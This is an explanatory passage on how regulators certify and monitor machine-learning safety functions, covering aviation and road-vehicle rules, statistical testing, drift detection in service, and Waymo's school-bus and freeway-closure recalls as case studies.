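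A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been developing a process standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. The standard was still a draft in mid-2025. The committee limited the planned first version to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before approval. Even after publication, an applicant can rely on such a standard only if the aviation authority accepts it as a way to meet the rules.

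In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, whose behaviour stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. The FAA plans to begin with lower-risk applications and use the experience to develop methods for more critical ones. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility stays with the people who design and operate the system. The roadmap sets no accuracy threshold or standard test for approval, so an applicant has to agree on a method with the FAA for each project.

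### The competent and careful driver

Road regulators have moved faster, adopting UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 in June 2026. According to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties voted for the GTR, including China, the EU and the United States, and three abstained. The two texts have the same technical requirements.

Both require an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and the manufacturer has to show this in its safety case. Sidley notes that the draft GTR also contained general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical performance requirements.

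The benchmark therefore needs interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance under which manufacturers explain how they define the benchmark driver and allow for national differences. They can use reference drivers, required behaviours or both, and the draft doesn't presume that any approach is better.

A reference driver can be a simple model, like the one in UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, for situations where another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration due to gravity. At 25 km/h, this driver would travel 8 metres before braking and 3.2 metres while stopping, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. If a pedestrian stepped out 9 metres ahead, the driver would hit them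 at about 21 km/h. The shuttle responds within half a second and could stop on a dry road in 6.5 metres, but if it failed to brake and hit the pedestrian, the manufacturer could still argue that the careful driver would have hit them.

Crash statistics provide another reference, but they include careless drivers. Suppose drunk and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and cause 40% of the crashes. The remaining drivers then have a crash rate of 0.6 / 0.9, or 67% of the average. A vehicle that crashed 20% less often than the average driver would still crash more often than they do. An assessor should therefore ask how the manufacturer selected the drivers in its data, as the draft guidance suggests.

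Regulators also have to decide what counts as another road user, because the definition determines which collisions the safety case has to address. In May 2026 UN experts considered a proposal from Sentient Futures to include animals. Some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. The draft already listed animal behaviour among the things that matter for driving.

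### Auditing the company as well as the vehicle

Both UN texts require an audited safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding hazards, making safety decisions and learning from incidents. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority checks the company's safety policy for clear principles, a safety organisation, evidence of commitment and ways to involve staff. The guidance also covers the qualifications of people who make safety decisions.

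Such an audit is useful because the assessor can repeat only a small part of the manufacturer's work. If engineers can report a problem with the test data without fear for their jobs, the manufacturer's results deserve more trust. But a well-run company can still produce a detector that misses wheelchair users, so the assessor also has to trace at least some claims back to the original recordings and labels.

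The UN rules assume that the driving software is frozen, so the assessor can connect this evidence to one version of the model. This is harder with the systems Lee and colleagues discuss, where an application may use another company's language model that changes without notice. A shuttle manufacturer that buys its detector from a supplier could face a similar problem unless its contract forbids unannounced updates.

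### Type approval and self-certification

The EU, Japan and South Korea use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation 185 is for countries that use this system. Sandhu and colleagues explain that an approval from one authority is valid in the other countries that apply the regulation, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the process in each.

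Under mutual recognition, if the authority that grants an approval overlooks a fault, the vehicle can enter other countries without anyone there having examined the safety case. The first authority's competence is therefore very important. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements for authorities' competence also applied to those that receive approvals from elsewhere. The British representative said they applied only to authorities that grant approvals.

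The United States and Canada use self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the national standards and can sell it without prior approval. GTR 26 has no direct legal force in either country. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each party to the agreement is expected to start its national process for adopting all or part of a GTR. If a party decides that it can't, it gives the UN forum its reasons in writing.

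A safety case is hard to fit into US vehicle law. Sidley points out that federal standards must be specific and objective, while a safety case leaves the manufacturer to justify its own tests and thresholds. The firm therefore thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the GTR into its regulations. In May 2026, Inside Global Tech reported that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. Canada is more likely to use the text. Transport Canada's *United Nations Global Technical Regulation automated driving systems* asked the public whether the draft overlooked any risks in Canadian driving conditions.

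China has written its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A Chinese representative told the UN working group that the national rules build on the draft GTR but are more detailed.

The EU also has its own regulation, 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted four years before the UN rules.

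| | UN Regulation 185 | GTR 26 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision before sale | Type approval by an authority | Depends on national law | Type approval by an authority |
| Benchmark | A competent and careful human driver | The same | No more risk than manual driving in comparable services |
| Uses covered | Any use within the declared ODD | The same | Set areas, fixed routes and automated valet parking, in the 2022 text |
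| Main evidence | Safety case and audited safety management | The same | Safety documentation, safety management and listed tests |

The hospital shuttle would fit the EU's category for fixed routes. Under the 2022 definition, it would be compared with a manually driven vehicle in a similar service, so the benchmark might be a professional bus driver, who could be harder to match than the average motorist. EU approval leaves member states free to regulate where and how such vehicles operate, so the city could still keep the shuttle off a road outside a school.

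Type approval can stop a dangerous vehicle before it reaches the public, while self-certification lets a company gain experience sooner and leaves regulators to intervene afterwards. Type approval is safer only if the authority has people who can find errors in the safety case. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the UN rules as the start of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive proof that the technology works.

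### The Oxa tractor

In December 2026, the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified a driverless tractor with learned safety functions. The tractor tows goods around ports and logistics yards, using a driving system developed by the British company Oxa. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports that TÜV SÜD assessed the tractor's obstacle detection, collision avoidance and cybersecurity. TÜV SÜD says it had not previously certified machinery in which AI performs safety functions.

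The assessment used the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, told Browning that manufacturers will then no longer be able to approve machine-learning safety functions themselves. They will need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by an EU member state, before they can put the CE mark on the machine and sell it in Europe. Newman's description is broader than the regulation's wording, which refers to "self-evolving behaviour" without defining it and may not cover frozen models.

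A port yard is a good place to begin because the operator can control who enters, limit speeds and keep pedestrians away from most routes, which makes the ODD much simpler than a city's. But a joint venture will use the first certified tractors in a working port in Dubai, where strong sun, dust and heat may affect the sensors differently than in a European yard. Browning reports no miss rate or operating limits for the tractor. A buyer would need both, as well as evidence from similar conditions, to know whether the certificate's safety case applies to their own port.

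### The delayed duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets further duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, by Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, reported in September 2025 that there was still no detailed scheme for assessing whether a system complied, because the technical standards were unfinished.

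The EU has since postponed the duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, 2 August 2028. For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves most requirements to those sectors' rules, so it wouldn't determine what evidence the shuttle needs.

The delay gives standards bodies time to write tests that assessors can apply consistently, but some systems will enter use before the duties apply. While waiting for the standards, assessors can still ask for the same evidence, since a hospital or port can require it in a contract.

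### Weapons and deliberate distribution shift

Field conditions differ from test conditions by accident in most civilian uses, but in war an opponent changes them on purpose. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, therefore requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

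The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the review can be waived if there is an urgent military need. A weapon must be tested again if its operation changes, for example through machine learning.

Test statistics give less assurance for weapons than for road vehicles because an enemy can deliberately change what the system encounters. Suppose a weapon correctly ignores 3,000 randomly chosen civilian vehicles in tests. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its error rate for vehicles from the same distribution. An enemy who discovers that a certain roof rack makes a truck look like a missile launcher to the weapon can put that rack on hundreds of civilian trucks. The error rate for those trucks could then be close to 100%, even though the test result was correct for the original mix. Testing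 by teams that try to deceive the weapon can find some such weaknesses, but their tricks can't represent everything a future opponent might try.

### What an authority should be willing to certify

People who accept most of this evidence still disagree about which learned systems deserve approval.

| Position | What it permits | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify on statistical evidence | Systems with a defined use and a measured error rate | Anyone can repeat the test | Very low error rates take too much testing |
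| Confine the learned part | Systems where another component makes failure tolerable | Needs much less evidence about the network | Both parts may fail together |
| Refuse critical uses for now | Only uses where an error does limited harm | Avoids relying on unsupported claims | May keep a more dangerous human or older system in use |

Schweighofer and colleagues at the testing company TÜV Austria, Johannes Kepler University Linz and partner organisations argue for statistical certification. Their method requires a precise statistical definition of where the system will be used, minimum performance levels based on risk, and a test on independent samples from that setting. In their audits, they have found developers who let test data influence training, defined the setting poorly, ignored biases or had no way to notice later changes.

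This works well when an occasional error is acceptable. If a factory needs a system that correctly judges 99% of its welds, judging 300 random welds without an error gives 95% confidence that it does, provided later welds come from the same distribution. TÜV Austria sells such assessments, so it has an interest in showing they are feasible, but the calculation doesn't depend on who performs it. The method becomes impractical for the shuttle if the network has no backup. Showing that it fails at most twice per million encounters would take 1.5 million encounters without a failure, or 300 years on the route.

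Confining the network's role reduces the requirement to 3,000 recorded encounters and 3,000 simulated runs. This is the best approach for the shuttle, because stopping is usually safe and a simple program can do it. It suits an aircraft less well, because an aircraft has no simple backup. The tests also can't show whether the network and the backup might fail together, so the assessor has to judge that.

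The case for refusal is strongest where an error would be catastrophic and no simple backup exists. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For an airliner's flight controls, testing can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and conventional software already does the job, so little is lost by refusing a learned controller that has no backup.

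If the assessor refuses the shuttle, people will travel in a bus with a human driver, who may also fail to brake for a pedestrian. Suppose human drivers on the route fail to brake in time for 10 pedestrians in every million encounters. If the network and the lidar program fail independently, the upper limit on the shuttle's failure rate is 1 per million, a tenth of the drivers' rate. If spray causes 1% of the network's misses and blinds the lidar too, the limit rises to 11 per million, slightly above the drivers' rate. The assessor could reasonably approve the shuttle for dry weather and withhold approval for wet roads until the engineers have tested both sensors in spray.

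## Watching the system in service and reopening the approval

If the assessor approves the hospital shuttle for dry weather, the approval depends on assumptions about the future, for example that next year's pedestrians will resemble the recorded ones. Only records from service can show whether those assumptions hold. The approval should therefore state what the operator will record, what results will trigger an alarm, and how the service will change after an alarm.

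### What to record

Collisions are too rare to give an early warning, so the operator also needs to record near misses. Engineers often define them by time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the shuttle is 6 metres from a cyclist and approaching at 5 metres a second, the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. The operator might log every case below 1.5 seconds, along with every departure from the ODD and every intervention by remote staff.

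Each count needs a denominator. Four near misses with cyclists in a month mean little unless the operator also knows how many cyclists the shuttle met. Each record also needs to include the software version, because an update may change the rate.

These logs leave out the most worrying failures. If the network doesn't detect a pedestrian, the shuttle doesn't brake hard and the log shows nothing unusual. The lidar program can reveal some of these misses without anyone watching the recording, because it sometimes brakes for a person the network didn't report. People also have to check a random sample of recordings for pedestrians that both systems missed. Repeating the test behind the approval, 3,000 encounters without a miss, would take one shuttle about seven months and a hundred similar shuttles about two days.

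### Testing whether the inputs have changed

Checking answers is slow, so many monitors look only at inputs. In 2019 Stephan Rabanser, Stephan Günnemann and Zachary Lipton compared ways of detecting changes in inputs in *Failing Loudly*. They altered standard image collections, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing most of one class, and tried to detect the change from unlabelled samples. Comparing images pixel by pixel is impractical, so they first reduced each image to a few numbers. The best method overall compared the distribution of an ordinary classifier's output scores before and after the change.

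One standard comparison is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each possible score, it takes the share of old cases at or below that score and the share of new cases, and finds the largest gap between the two. With n cases in each sample, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

1.36 · √(2/n)

With 1,000 encounters from the shuttle's tests and 1,000 from this month, the limit is 6.1 percentage points. If 20% of the test encounters and 27% of this month's scored below 0.8, the 7-point gap exceeds the limit and raises an alarm.

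With 100,000 encounters in each sample, the limit falls to 0.6 points. Monitoring the inputs to a large fleet will therefore detect harmless shifts, such as more people wearing pale coats in summer. It can also miss a harmful change, because a concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged.

Newer methods try to raise an alarm only when errors increase. In 2021 Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed tests that use checked answers and stay valid however often someone looks at the results. A simple test of this kind works like a bet. Suppose the approved error rate is 1%. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, doubles it after each wrong answer, and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 after each right one. If the true error rate is 1% or lower, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the rate is 3% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 300 checked answers on average.

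Two other methods work without checked answers. In 2022 Tom Ginsberg and colleagues trained extra classifiers to agree with the original on its training data but disagree with it on field data. If they can disagree much more on field data than on ordinary test data, the training data don't determine the right answers in the field. In 2024 Salim Amoukou and colleagues replaced the missing answers with a second model's predictions of when the first would be wrong, but the second model may also fail after the shift.

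### How long an alarm takes

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week and has 2 near misses per million miles. A software update or a new type of scooter then doubles the rate to 4. If the operator investigates whenever a week has 5 or more near misses, 5% of normal weeks will trigger a false alarm. After the change, the alarm will go off in only 37% of weeks.

Pooling four weeks of data makes the change easier to detect. The expected count is then 8 before the change and 16 after it. An alarm set at 14 catches the change 73% of the time and goes off falsely in 3% of normal four-week periods. But the operator may have to wait four weeks for a result.

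Keeping a running total works better than counting over fixed periods. The statistician E. S. Page published this method, now called CUSUM, in 1954. In this example, the operator adds each week's near misses to a total, subtracts 3, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. An alarm goes off when the total reaches 5. Five weeks in a row with 4 near misses each would trigger it, although no single week would have triggered the weekly alarm.

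| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in catching the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 near misses in a week | 19 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| 14 near misses in a four-week period | 117 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| Running total of 5 | 188 weeks | 5.2 weeks |

The delays are calculated for a change that comes at the start of a period or when the running total is zero. The weekly rule is fastest, but someone would have to investigate nearly three false alarms a year. Those investigations may be worthwhile if each one costs little and each week of delay means two more near misses.

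At its recent mileage and crash rate, Waymo would have about two serious-injury crashes a year. If that number doubled to four, an alarm set to go off at five crashes in a year would do so in only 37% of years. Monitoring therefore has to rely on more frequent events, including traffic violations that hurt nobody.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars have a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of how that feature went wrong. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car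 drove on. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September.

On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past the stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

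Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release. The fix reached all affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo filed a formal recall on 10 December, covering the software of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

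By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. Its lawyer wrote that five came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The rollout lasted until 17 November, so those five don't prove that updated cars were still failing. Waymo said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

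The district also asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, and the company refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to suspend operations once it has proof that its software breaks traffic rules. A company that sets those criteria only after an incident has a financial reason to make them hard to meet, so an authority should agree on them with the operator before release.

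Incidents continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US accident investigator, described one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The cause was at least partly a human mistake, which no change to the car's predictions would have prevented. The board is also investigating an incident on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

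On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In its filing, the agency said "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

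The fix could have reduced incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix included about nine months of school. If the cars illegally passed 20 buses in the first period and 27 in the second, 57% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 3. The rate per mile would have fallen further, because the fleet was driving nearly twice as far each week by the spring. But fixing this fault should have nearly eliminated such incidents, so three a month would mean that the fix was incomplete or that there was another cause.

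Waymo's reply leaves a similar gap. A citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, and few school buses run in summer. To judge the claim, an assessor would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met since March. If they had met 10,000 and passed none illegally, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the violation rate of about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

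NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and hasn't yet determined what caused the later ones. Whether a learned component was at fault is also unknown. Prediction software for self-driving cars often uses neural networks, but Waymo's recall report doesn't specify whether the method it changed used one. The error may have come from the predictions, from hand-written rules that used them, or from the combination.

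### Closed freeway lanes and hand signals

Waymo also had to recall its software twice because its cars entered closed parts of freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving, took steps to improve the cars' response to closures, and then lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

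*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and that three more did so on 9 November. It adds that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a second recall. It was still developing a remedy in late November.

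The false-alarm rates assume independent events, but several cars often entered the same closure, so their entries were not independent. Neither were the fleet's junction crossings during the San Francisco power cut. An operator should count the seven cars of 18 May as one event when testing for a trend, but as seven when estimating the danger to road workers.

On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall about people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November. A test in which the officer stays in view would not have exposed this fault.

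The freeway restrictions show that an authority can narrow an approval without withdrawing it. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo similarly tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. A narrower ODD takes effect at once and needs no new evidence about the model, provided the system can reliably detect when it is outside the limits.

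### Reporting duties

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report to the authority. The UN's earlier guidelines on validating automated driving distinguish prompt reports of safety-critical events from periodic reports of overall performance. The guidelines give the reporting three purposes: to check that the risk in the field matches the safety case, to add scenarios to those testers use, and to share lessons with other manufacturers. An authority can also use the reports to decide whether to reopen an approval.

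US rules require companies to report crashes promptly. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA that day and filed the required report five days later, according to the agency. But the rules on crashes don't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, which helps explain why NHTSA first heard about the Atlanta incident from the media. An authority should therefore require manufacturers to report serious traffic violations too, along with how many times their cars were in situations where each violation could have occurred.

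Public access to the reports is a separate problem. Writing for the European Transport Safety Council, Avenoso (2026) says in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that Europe's transparency and investigation systems have not kept up with cars that steer and overtake under a driver's supervision. When totals are confidential, as in the NHTSA query, outsiders cannot check whether a fix worked.

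### Which evidence an update invalidates

After an update, the assessor has to decide which parts of the safety case still hold. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the specifications of a learned component change together with its training data, its operating conditions and the evidence from its use. In practice, the manufacturer can record which version of each component every piece of evidence depends on. For the shuttle, such a record might lead to these decisions:

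| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained pedestrian network | Its 3,000 encounters and the review of shared failures | The geometric proof for the lidar program |
| New camera | The network's encounters and any thresholds for unfamiliar objects | Braking tests |
| New tyres or brakes | Stopping distances, the simulator's calibration and the lidar program's range | The network's encounters |
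| Longer route | The match between recorded and future pedestrians, and the position of the fog sensor | The geometric proof, on similar ground |

The record has to cover every connection between components. In Waymo's August release, engineers changed the prediction method, but the failure appeared in an older feature that used the predictions. Testing the predictions alone might have shown an improvement. The engineers also had to retest every feature that used the predictions, including how the cars behave around stopped buses.

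Recordings make retesting less work because engineers can run the old and new networks on the same 10,000 recorded encounters and examine only those where the networks disagree. Suppose they disagree on 40, and the new network is right in 30 and the old one in the other 10. The new network makes 20 fewer mistakes overall, but if 8 of its 10 new mistakes involve wheelchair users, the operator shouldn't release it. A version that passes this comparison still needs closed-loop tests.

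### Public roads as a laboratory

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that European approval of driverless vehicles has removed the boundary between testing and deployment. Eriksson examined EU Regulation 2022/1426 and added a fourth kind of opacity to Burrell's three, for behaviour that emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment. The regulation limits where the vehicles may drive, tests how the whole vehicle behaves in scenarios, and relies on road tests and monitoring after sale for much of the rest. In Eriksson's view, the uncertainty remains at approval and both the rules and the technology are continually adjusted afterwards, which makes the public subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory".

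That description is accurate, but the uncertainty would remain under any approval process. Suppose a fault causes a dangerous event once in 10 million miles. A pilot program of a million miles has about a 10% chance of encountering it, while a fleet that drives two million miles a week will encounter it about once every five weeks. Use on public roads is the only practical way to discover events this rare that nobody has thought to simulate.

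The objection is strongest on consent. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi, but road workers and children leaving a school bus don't choose to share the road with it. These bystanders are owed protection more than an explanation afterwards, so the operator should have to limit how much harm a new fault can do before anyone corrects it.

Staged release limits the harm from a faulty update by giving new software to a few vehicles first. Suppose an update causes a dangerous event once per million miles on average, and fixing it takes eight weeks after the first event, as long as Waymo needed for the school-bus fix. If the whole fleet has the update and drives two million miles a week, about 16 more events would be expected before the fix. If only 5% of the fleet has it, the expected number is about 0.8. Returning those cars to the old version after the first event would reduce it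 further.

Staging also has drawbacks. The first event would take ten weeks on average to appear in the smaller group, and if the update also corrects an older fault, 95% of the fleet keeps that fault in the meantime. A fault that causes one event per 100 million miles would take about 19 years to appear in the smaller group. The operator has to release the update to the whole fleet long before then, without knowing whether it has such a fault.
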